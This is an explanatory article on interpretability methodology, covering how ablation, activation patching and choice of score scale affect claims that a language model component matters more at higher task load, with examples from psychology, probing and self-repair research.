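# Testing whether a component of a language model matters more when the task gets harder

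## What it means for a component to matter only under load

Large language models are neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Their inner workings are learned in training rather than written by hand, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which part of a model does what. A common method is to disable one part and measure how much worse the model does. If a model can no longer continue "Monday, Tuesday" without a certain part, that part was probably involved in listing the days in order.

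Researchers sometimes report that a component matters little when a task is easy but a good deal more when the model has to track more items or carry out more steps. If this is true, the model relies on the component only when the task demands it. But performance on hard tasks may be fragile in general. Almost any disturbance could hurt a model more on hard items than on easy ones, so a larger drop on hard items after removing a component is, by itself, weak evidence about that component.

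### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design using the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

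A layer usually holds several attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of their contents, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can delete one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. The deletion does affect everything further up, because later layers read the sum.

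*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, a kind of attention head found in models of 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A successor head raises the score of "Tuesday" when given "Monday" and of "February" when given "January". The same heads also take part in other tasks, so the name describes only part of what they do.

A component here is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head or a layer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also count single neurons, token embeddings and directions in activation space. Activations are the numbers a model computes on a given input, and a direction is a fixed pattern across them, such as one that distinguishes one letter of the alphabet from another.

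### Taking a component out

Ablating a component means removing its contribution while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Another value has to replace that contribution, and the choice of value matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. For example, a researcher could run a model on "If this is Monday, the next is", zero a successor head's output, and measure how far the probability of "Tuesday" falls. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the model BERT in 2019 and found that most contributed very little. If ablating a head has little effect, the head may be useless or redundant, or the test may not have required what it does. Claims that a component matters only under load start from this last possibility.

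Zeroing a head could wreck the model even if the head carries no information about the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds the same large constant to the residual stream whatever the input. Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, drawn at random. In the "Monday" example, the replacement might be the output the head produced for a sentence about March, which is a normal value for that head but the wrong one for the question.

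A head's output on input x is h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resampling keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with δ from another input.

Li and Janson point out that a filler can do harm in two ways. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To estimate its size, they searched for the constant filler that does the least damage. They tested it on a task where the small model GPT-2 has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, this optimal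 constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage these usual methods measured on this task was due to spoofing.

The choice of filler matters less in some cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros as the filler and 36.3% with means. But the problem is more serious in a load study. If a filler misleads the model more when the prompt contains more items to confuse, the extra damage at high load comes from the filler rather than from the loss of the component.

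Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the answer.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting one component with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run.

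If "Paris" appears in the third run but not in the second, the patched component carries information that determines the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of patching matters. Patching from the good prompt into the corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer. Patching the other way tests whether the model needs that activation, and amounts to resample ablation with a carefully chosen substitute. The choice of prompts also determines which components the experiment can find. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum reveals components that depend on which landmark is named, but not those that register only that the sentence is in English or concerns a place.

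### Load is not difficulty

Load is how much a task requires the model to hold or compute. The experimenter sets it as a number of items, entities or steps, and can state it before running any model. Difficulty is how badly the intact model does on a test example, and it depends on the model and on many factors besides load.

The N-back task, which psychologists use to study working memory, can measure both load and difficulty. Letters arrive one at a time, and the subject reports whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. N is the load. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models on this task and scored them by sensitivity (d′), which is the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread. A score of 0 means chance. The median fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N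 = 6, so in these results difficulty rose with load.

Difficulty can vary while load stays the same. Some of Gong's non-matching letters were lures, which repeat a letter from a nearby but wrong position. At N = 2, the median model wrongly answered "match" to 79% of the lures one step away from the target and to 4% of the other non-matches. Difficulty can even fall while load rises. When Gong erased half of the letter information belonging to the distracting items in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, the model reached a d′ of 3.38 at N = 3, against 2.42 for the untouched model at N = 2. Input format can also change difficulty at a fixed load. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026), a model that had to track positions on a grid did much worse when the grid came as an image than when it came as text, even at 1-back.

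Research on pruning, which shrinks a model by permanently deleting parts of it, provides the opposite case, where problems are equally difficult but apparently differ in demand. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) took 28 programming problems that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had solved in every attempt, so the problems were equally easy as judged by the intact model's errors. They split the problems into halves by the length of the model's original answers, then removed 30% of the width of its feed-forward blocks. Accuracy fell from 100% to 65.0% on the half with shorter answers and to 29.9% on the half with longer ones.

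The comparison has only fourteen problems on each side, and answer length is a loose proxy for load because the experimenters did not set it. Song and Zheng say that length may reflect several demands at once. A score of 100% also hides how close the model came to getting a problem wrong. Still, the result shows that the intact model's accuracy on an item does not determine how damage will affect performance on that item. Damage also does not always reduce performance more on harder tasks. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) found that in one set of household requests, heavy pruning generally reduced models' performance more on the simple and medium requests than on the complex ones.

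Older work often treated the two ideas as one. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) claimed that deleting a model's smallest weights does the most harm on "difficult" tasks. One of its experiments made a task harder by giving the model fewer training examples, which changes what the model has learned but not what it must hold or compute for each item.

Sorting items by load also avoids an arithmetical problem with sorting them by the intact model's errors. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, ablation can't lower the score on an item the intact model already fails or raise it on an item the model gets right. Sorting by those same answers therefore builds a pattern into the results before any component is ablated.

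### A difference of differences

The ablation effect is the intact model's score minus the ablated model's score on the same test items. The load interaction is the ablation effect at high load minus the ablation effect at low load. The invented figures below are the percentages of correct answers on a task when the model has to remember two things and when it has to remember eight.

| | Intact model | Component ablated | Ablation effect |
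|---|---|---|---|
| Low load (2 items) | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| High load (8 items) | 70 | 45 | 25 |

The load interaction is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. Measuring it requires all four cells. The bottom row alone shows that the component matters at high load, but this would also be true if removing it lowered performance by 25 points at every load. The "intact" column alone shows only that eight items are harder than two.

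One can also take the differences in the other order. Going from two items to eight, the intact model loses 25 points and the ablated model loses 45, and 45 − 25 is again 20. Saying that the component matters more under load therefore means the same as saying that the model is more sensitive to load without it.

Papers define the gap differently. Li and Janson use loss, a measure of error, and subtract the intact model's loss from the ablated model's, so a positive number still means damage. By default, they compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's output rather than with the correct answer. The two standards nearly agree on easy items. On hard items, where the intact model is often wrong, an ablation that turned a wrong answer into a right one would count as damage under their standard and as an improvement under the other. A study of load has to use the same standard in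 all four cells.

### Larger, absent, or different

"This component matters under load" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The weakest claim is that ablating the component has a larger effect at high load than at low load. A positive load interaction supports this claim if it is estimated precisely enough to exclude zero. The component may well contribute on easy items too.

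A stronger claim is that the component has an effect at high load and none at low load. The size of the interaction cannot establish this, because ablation effects of 0 and 20 give the same interaction as the 5 and 25 in the table. The claim requires a precise estimate of the low-load effect that is close to zero. A statistically nonsignificant result is not enough, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. A perfect score at low load is also not enough if the task was so easy that the model could lose some ability and still answer correctly.

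*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, makes roughly this kind of claim about a set of activation patterns called the J-space. Each pattern is a sparse combination of directions drawn from a set with one direction per vocabulary token, and each direction, on average, makes the model more likely to say its token at some point. The paper reports that with the J-space suppressed, the model still speaks fluently, parses its input and makes many automatic inferences, but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. However, speaking fluently and reasoning in several steps are different tasks, not two load levels of one task, so the contrast might reflect the kind of work involved as much as the amount.

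The strongest claim is that the component does a different job at high load. Patching can show this, but ablation cannot, because it measures how much the model loses and not what the component was contributing. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts of the form "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier research on two or three such pairs had found that models answer by position, working out which clause mentions pie and retrieving the name from that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list to 20 groups and patched in activations from a second prompt, designed so that each possible retrieval method would produce a different answer.

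In gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, position alone determined the answer only near the start and end of the list. For groups in the middle, position accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on two other methods, using the word "pie" to find its partner and following a direct pointer to the answer. This is good evidence that the model solves the task differently as the list grows. It is not yet evidence that any one head changes what it does, because the patch replaced the entire residual stream at the last token.

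### Other ways to get a larger effect on hard items

Suppose an experiment has produced a positive load interaction. Any of the following could explain it, alone or together:

- The scale of the score may create the pattern: in the table above, ablation doubles the error rate at low load (5% to 10%) and less than doubles it at high load (30% to 55%), so a researcher who counted in ratios of errors would report the opposite result.
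- The ablation may do general damage, of a sort that any disturbance of the same size would do, and hard items may simply tolerate damage less well.
- Backup components may cover for the loss at low load and fail to keep up at high load; *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured a backup response of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B after ablating the heads that retrieve information from the prompt.
- The intervention may remove more when the input is longer, because it acts at every token position and a heavier load often means more tokens.
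- The model may switch to another strategy at high load, one that happens to run through the ablated component.
- The model may really recruit the component, using it more for the same job because the task now requires more of that job.

Ablating heads can cause general damage that looks like the loss of a specialized component. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablated five randomly chosen heads, performance dropped by 6.0% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and by 0.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages. Five random heads are unlikely to have a special role in mathematics, yet researchers cite a similar pattern as evidence that particular heads do. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the mathematics figure varied a lot (its standard deviation was 5.8).

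Ablating random heads can do much of the damage that ablating selected heads does. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), ablating 512 of a model's 1,920 heads, selected because they seemed to matter for reasoning, left it with 28% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, while ablating 512 other heads, chosen at random, left it with 37%. Only the nine-point difference is evidence that the selected heads matter more. A test for a load interaction therefore needs a matched control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of other components of the same size in the same layers.

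Length is more difficult to control for, because harder tasks usually take more text. Song and Zheng's model wrote an average of 3,489 tokens for one programming benchmark and 270 for an easier one, and a removed component is missing for every token the model writes. Adding people and foods to a list also lengthens the prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate analysis to distinguish the effect of the number of groups from that of text length. The N-back task mostly avoids this problem because Gong's test sequences contain 24 letters whatever N is.

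A change of strategy sometimes shows in a model's answers. A model that cannot manage 4-back might in effect be doing 2-back, in which case the nominal load would no longer describe its actual task. Gong checked which N best fitted each model's answers and found that it differed from the assigned N in 14 of 90 cases, all of them in small models at N = 4 or above, the conditions that a study of high load would rely on.

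## Why the scale of the score can create or hide the effect

A load interaction compares two drops in a score, so the result depends on which drops count as equal. The same change inside a model can lower accuracy from 98% to 95% in one case and from 70% to 46% in another, even though the second drop looks much larger.

### One ablation on four scales

The odds of a correct answer are the probability that the model is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that is right 98% of the time on an easy task has odds of 49 to 1, and if it is right 70% of the time on a hard task, its odds there are 2.33 to 1. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the log-odds by 1 on every item, easy or hard. This divides the odds by about 2.72, so 49 becomes 18.0 and 2.33 becomes 0.86. Accuracy then falls from 98% to 94.7% on the easy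 task and from 70% to 46.2% on the hard one.

A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the component matters about seven times as much under load. In log-odds it matters equally at both loads. The curve that turns log-odds into accuracy is steep in the middle and almost flat near the top, so a model that starts at 98% can lose a lot before its accuracy shows it. Two other common ways of scoring the same four results give two more answers:

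| Score | Effect at low load | Effect at high load | Load interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 3.3 | 23.8 | +20.5 |
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 0.03 | 0.42 | +0.38 |
| Minus the logarithm of the error rate | 0.97 | 0.58 | −0.38 |

The last row reverses the conclusion, because the ablation multiplies errors by 2.6 at low load but only by 1.8 at high load. All four scores rank the four results in the same order, from 98% down to 46%, and differ only in how far apart they place them. An interaction is called removable if it disappears on another scale that keeps the results in the same order.

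Converting accuracy into log-odds after the experiment does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the 70% on the hard task is an average over two equal groups of items, one that the model gets right 96% of the time and one that it gets right 44% of the time. Lowering the log-odds by 1 on every item reduces the average to 56.1%, but the log-odds of the average fall by only 0.60. The researcher would report less damage at high load, although the log-odds fell by the same amount on every item. To avoid this, researchers have to convert each item's score before averaging, which requires the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, not just whether the model was right.

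### When a floor hides a real interaction

Limits on a score can also hide an interaction. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, a model that doesn't know the answer guesses and is right 25% of the time. If the ablation lowers the log-odds of knowing the answer by 1 at low load and by 3 at high load, the interaction is large on that scale.

| | Knows the answer (intact → ablated) | Accuracy (intact → ablated) | Effect on accuracy |
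|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 88% → 73% | 91% → 80% | 11 points |
| High load | 12% → 1% | 34% → 26% | 8 points |

Measured by accuracy, the component appears to matter slightly less under load. The intact model was only nine points above chance at high load, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The same problem occurs in experiments on people. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, 9 of the 20 participants who had studied the material only twice scored zero after a week. The paper acknowledges that this floor might have concealed faster forgetting in that group.

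If scores are near ceiling at low load, some of the damage there is hidden, which inflates the load interaction. A floor at high load hides damage there and shrinks the interaction. Gong's N-back results are at risk of this floor problem. The median model's d′ was about five times as high at N = 1 as at N = 6, so an ablation that removed all of its sensitivity would lower d′ about five times as much at N = 1.

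### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the general problem for research on human memory. Experimenters measure the probability of a correct response to learn about something behind it, such as the quality of the stored information. Most theories specify only that the relation is monotonic, meaning that better information always gives more correct responses. Loftus invented an experiment in which people forgot more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in a second, and drew four curves that could connect quality to probability. With two of the curves, quality also fell faster in the first condition. With the third it fell equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth it fell more slowly in the first.

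A crossover interaction remains under any monotonic change of scale. If ablation raises the score at low load and lowers it at high load, it will do so on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines cross with either variable on the horizontal axis, so a load interaction also qualifies if the intact model does at least as well at high load as at low load, but the ablated model does worse at high load than at low load.

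Both cases follow from one rule. Write L and L′ for the intact and ablated scores at low load, and H and H′ for those at high load. If H ≥ L and H′ < L′, or if L′ ≥ L and H′ < H, then for any increasing function f,

f(H) − f(H′) > f(L) − f(L′).

The usual result meets neither condition. Ablation hurts performance at both loads, and the intact model does worse at high load, so some change of scale will always make the effect of ablation equal at the two loads.

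Knowing the shape of the curve that relates the score to the underlying quantity can help. Loftus shows that if the score rises ever more slowly as the quantity increases (a negatively accelerated curve), an interaction is still interpretable when the lines spread apart towards higher scores, but ambiguous when they come together. Unfortunately, the typical load result is the ambiguous kind, because the intact and ablated models are close together on easy items, where scores are high, and far apart on hard ones. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped helps no more than knowing only that it is monotonic, since an S-shaped curve bends both ways.

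Testing more levels of load does not help either, so long as the component is simply on or off. A researcher could test ten loads and find a steadily growing gap that some change of scale would still remove. Three levels of both variables allow a further test, called double cancellation. Suppose a researcher runs a model at three loads with a component at full strength, at half strength and removed. If load and ablation each simply add their own amount to some hidden quantity, then certain comparisons between cells force others. Loftus gives this example, with rows r, q and p and columns a, b and c:

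| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Here rb is greater than qc (0.70 against 0.65), and qa is greater than pb (0.45 against 0.35). If the effects were additive, then r + b > q + c and q + a > p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But ra is 0.50 and pc is 0.55, so no monotonic change of scale can remove this interaction, even though every row and every column keeps the same order. The test would suit ablation work well, because researchers can scale a component's contribution by any factor. However, sampling noise can reverse a gap as small as 0.05.

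*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if the driver was going 60. Neither speed nor time is near a floor or a ceiling here. Floors and ceilings are just the most visible cases of a curved relation between what researchers measure and what they want to know. Likewise, equal ablation effects at two loads do not show that load makes no difference, because they would be unequal on another scale.

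If a component has an effect at high load and none at low load, the intact and ablated lines touch at low load without crossing. Loftus treated this as an interaction that no change of scale could remove, since a zero difference is zero on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues add a separate category for it, "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on showing that the low-load effect really is zero, and a nonsignificant test cannot show that.

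Researchers often overlook this. When Wagenmakers and colleagues read the 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions in two-by-two designs. By their classification, 4 were crossovers, 42 were borderline and 20 were removable. They also showed made-up results with a removable interaction to 100 students and faculty members, and 4 recognized that it was removable. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that right-or-wrong outcomes and bounded scales are especially prone to the problem. Most language model benchmarks use these measures.

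### What log-probability, logit difference and d′ assume

Log-probability falls by the same amount whenever the correct answer's probability halves, whether from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. It has no floor, which makes it useful at high load. But it has a ceiling at zero, so an ablation has little visible effect when the correct answer's probability is close to 100%. Log-probability also depends on the total probability of the wrong answers combined, which can create a load interaction by itself.

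Suppose a prompt lists several names and the model has to pick one. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose also that the correct name's logit exceeds every other listed name's by 4 in the intact model and by 3 after the component is ablated, however long the list is. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of the correct name falls from 98.2% to 95.3% with two names, a loss of 0.03 nats of log-probability. With eight names it falls from 88.6% to 74.2%, a loss of 0.18 nats. The component adds 1 to the correct name's logit advantage in both cases, but the loss is larger with eight names because seven wrong names gain probability instead of one.

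The logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus that of one chosen wrong answer, falls by exactly 1 for both lists. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, which makes it a natural measure in a transformer, where logits are computed from the summed contributions in the residual stream. But it covers only one wrong answer. If an ablation makes the model favour a different wrong answer, the logit difference may not change even though the model now gets the question wrong. At high load there are more wrong answers, so measuring against only one of them captures less of the ablation's effect.

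Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the model tells matches from non-matches, separately from any general tendency to say "match". The usual formula assumes that the evidence behind the responses follows two bell curves of equal width, one for matches and one for non-matches. If an ablation widens one curve, d′ reflects that change in width as well as any change in the distance between the curves. It also has a practical floor at zero.

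### Whether any scale is the right one

Loftus allows that one scale can be privileged if a theory specifies exactly how the quantity of interest produces the response. The researcher can then convert the responses into that quantity and analyse it directly, which removes the problem of scale. He gives d′ as an example. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* similarly treats d′ as a more direct measure of memory than the proportion of words a person recalls.

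Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists. One of their examples is response time. Psychologists often explain response times with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The rate of gathering, called the drift rate, seems closer to the mental process than the response time is. But the drift rate may itself depend on the firing of neurons, and that on chemical changes, with a curved relation at each step. An interaction could therefore appear at one level and vanish at the next, even though each level describes something real. They do not object to reporting an interaction as a fact about the observed score. It is useful to know that, over a week, older people forget more of what they learned, whatever the reason. The error is to assume that the interaction also holds for the process behind the score.

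Language models seem to offer a way out, because researchers can read every internal quantity. However, they still have to decide which quantity expresses how much a component matters, and the answer depends on how components combine:

- If a model succeeds only when several independent steps all succeed, their success rates multiply, and damaging one step lowers the log-probability of success by a fixed amount.
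- If a model fails only when several independent backup routes all fail, their failure rates multiply, and removing one route raises the logarithm of the error rate by a fixed amount.
- If components each add evidence for one answer over another, removing one lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount.

These are the last three of the four scores in the table, and they gave interactions of +0.38, −0.38 and 0. A researcher who does not know which description fits the model cannot know which scale would show a constant contribution as constant. Real models probably mix all three, so no scale is the right one by default for a claim about a component's role. Percentage correct is a particularly poor choice because it cannot go below 0% or above 100% and matches none of the three descriptions.

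Even on a good scale, a component can matter more for a harder task simply because the model uses it more often. Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, ablation lowers this to 97%, and the task requires either two steps or eight. Ablation then lowers accuracy by 4 points with two steps and by 14 with eight. The loss in log-probability is four times as large with eight steps because the model uses the component four times as often, although the component matters equally at each step.

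### Resources and dissociations

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they used the effects of brain damage to infer how the mind is organized. Psychologists call it a dissociation when a patient fails one task but manages another. The damaged area might serve only the first task, or the first task might just be harder.

In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow provided a way to describe this second possibility. As Smith (2003) explains in *Course Handout*, they treated mental processes as competing for limited resources, such as processing effort and memory capacity, and plotted performance on a task against the resources available. Below some minimum, the person can't do the task at all. Above it, performance improves with more resources up to a point, after which adding more makes no difference. The task is resource-limited before that point and data-limited after it.

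An easy task may sit well out on the flat part of this curve. Suppose a system has 100 units of some general resource, and the easy task needs 40 while the hard task needs 90. Damage that removes half the units leaves the easy task unaffected and ruins the hard one, even though both use the same resource and the damaged part has no special role in either. Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* discusses this as a resource artefact. The argument applies directly to an ablated model tested at two loads, instead of a patient tested on two tasks. This problem is more serious than a poor choice of scale, because the effect at low load may be zero on every scale and still reveal nothing specific about the component.

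Anyone claiming a dissociation has to rule out the resource artefact as a more mundane explanation, whether or not they believe in a general resource. In a language model, "overall integrity of the computation" could take the place of the resource in that explanation. Psychologists have objected to the idea of a general resource. Jameson (1997) describes the criticism as strong but argues that a careful framework can accommodate it. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* replaces the single resource with several capacities and compares a person doing tasks to a manufacturer making products.

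The traditional remedy is a double dissociation, in which one patient does worse on the first task and another does worse on the second. The equivalent for load would compare ablations of two components, P and Q. These percentages are invented:

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95 | 70 |
| P ablated | 93 | 45 |
| Q ablated | 80 | 60 |

The model without P does worse than the model without Q at high load but better at low load. A single quantity, the amount of working machinery left, cannot determine performance at both loads, because the model with less of it would do worse at both. A monotonic change of scale does not alter these comparisons, so the result shows that P matters more relative to Q as load rises. It does not show that P's own effect grows on every scale, because a fall from 95 to 93 and one from 70 to 45 could be equal on some scale.

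Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce what looks like even a double dissociation. Suppose a process has a strength from 0 to 10. Task A improves as strength rises to 5 and then levels off, while task B improves only above 5. Lowering the strength from 5 to 2 hurts only A, and lowering it from 9 to 6 hurts only B. This pattern requires the two changes to start from different strengths. Two ablations of the same model, tested on the same items, start from the same strength, so they cannot produce it if performance on both tasks never falls as strength rises.

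Dunn and Kirsner propose looking instead for a reversed association, which requires at least three conditions. The scores on the two tasks change in the same direction between some pairs of conditions and in opposite directions between others. A single process that drove both scores monotonically could not produce this pattern, because the points would all lie on one curve that either always rises or always falls. The table for P and Q contains a reversed association. Both scores are lower in either ablated model than in the intact one, but from P ablated to Q ablated, the low-load score falls and the high-load score rises.

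This argument also assumes that removing working parts of a model never improves its performance, which may not hold for language models. When Gong erased half the letter information belonging to distracting items in one model, the model's N-back performance improved. If removal can help, a change in a single quantity could raise one score and lower the other, so a reversed association would not rule out a single-quantity explanation.

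Ruling out a single process does not show how separate the processes are. Chater's *How much can we learn from double dissociations?* considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Damage to the small parts they do not share could still produce a double dissociation, so the result would be a poor guide to the overall design. Shallice answered such doubts by relying on the clearest dissociations and on agreement with other evidence. In the areas he examined in detail, conclusions from patients matched those from experiments on healthy people, which he took as evidence that artefacts had not seriously misled researchers. Research on load in language models does not yet have a comparable set of independent findings to check its results against.

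### Headroom in probing

Probing has a closely related problem. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as the location of a city from its name. If the probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents that information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that the raw score means little without two reference points. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg then reports the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

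U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data changed so that each study became noisier relative to the real differences between studies, the probe's R² (the share of variation that a prediction explains) for the main target in the largest model fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data contained less information, and the model represented about the same share of it as before, although the raw score made its representation look worse.

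The correction also changed the reading of some well-known results. In earlier work, probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's classifier reached 92% to 98% from fragments of the conversation text alone, so the probes gave little evidence about the model. In contrast, probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% on Spanish–English translations after training on comparisons of numbers, while the text-only classifier was at chance. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these published probes and set it to the maximum of 1, so the shares are approximate. The method also measures only what a probe can read, not what the model uses.

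Ablation studies can borrow the idea by dividing each ablation effect by the intact model's margin above chance. In the multiple-choice example, the ablation removes 17% of the margin at low load and 94% at high load, so the interaction now shows. However, dividing by the margin is also a choice of scale, and it would still produce an interaction in the first example, where the ablation lowered the log-odds by the same amount at both loads. It is also unreliable when the margin is small. With 100 items, a score of 34% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, which is over half of the 9-point margin.

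### Results that hold on any reasonable scale

A crossover is the safest result, but a researcher can't count on ablation improving performance at low load. An experimenter can instead arrange for the intact model to do equally well at both loads, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call matching. To compare forgetting in younger and older people, for example, one could first find how much study time each person needs to recall half a list after an hour, and then test everyone at longer delays. For a language model, one could make the low-load items harder in another way, such as by using more confusing distractors, until the intact model scores the same at both loads. If ablation then lowers the high-load score more, the result holds on every monotonic scale, though the distractors might change what the component does.

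Song and Zheng's pruning experiment matched the two halves at the ceiling of the score. Matching them at around 75% would leave room for differences to show in both directions.

A double dissociation between two components, as with P and Q, also doesn't depend on the scale of the score. It has the added advantage of comparing the component with another one instead of testing it alone.

Where neither is possible, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest checking whether the interaction keeps its sign on several plausible scales, and for items or participants with high, medium and low performance. The invented example from the start, in which accuracy fell from 95% to 90% at low load and from 70% to 45% at high load, does fairly well on the first check. The interaction is +0.30 in log-odds, +0.39 in log-probability and +0.29 in z-scores, the units behind d′. It reverses only when measured as a ratio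 of errors, where it is −0.09. A researcher with good reason to doubt that the model relies on independent backup routes could discount that figure.

But the intact score of 95% is too close to the ceiling for the log-odds figure to be reliable. With 100 items at low load, one more correct answer from the intact model would raise its log-odds by 0.23 and remove most of the interaction. The estimate would be much less sensitive to one item at loads where the intact model scores between about 60% and 85%, on a task where chance is well below 60%.

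## Backup components and interactions between components

Removing a component can leave a model's output almost unchanged even if the intact model used it, because other components may then do more of the same work. A component that does the same work at every difficulty level could therefore seem to matter more on hard items because other components can compensate for its removal only on easy ones.

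### Self-repair

Self-repair is when later components make up for part of what an ablated component did. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect and its ablation effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. The ablation effect is how far the logit falls when the layer's output is missing. For most layers and prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information, which one would expect to lower the logit further.

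To find out why, they compared every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. One of their examples goes like this:

1. The intact model answers the prompt, and attention layer 18 adds a lot to the answer's logit.
2. The researchers replace layer 18's output with its output on other prompts, which reduces its direct effect to about zero.
3. Attention layer 20 now adds much more to the answer's logit than it did before.
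4. Some later feed-forward blocks, which normally push the answer's logit down, push it down less.
5. The final logit falls by much less than layer 18 had contributed.

Over 1,209 prompts, the responses in steps 3 and 4 restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training, so the earlier guess that models learn self-repair from dropout does not explain this result. McGrath and colleagues left open whether text length affects self-repair, which matters for any study where a heavier load means a longer prompt.

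Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation effect by assuming that a fixed share of the head's contribution was repaired.

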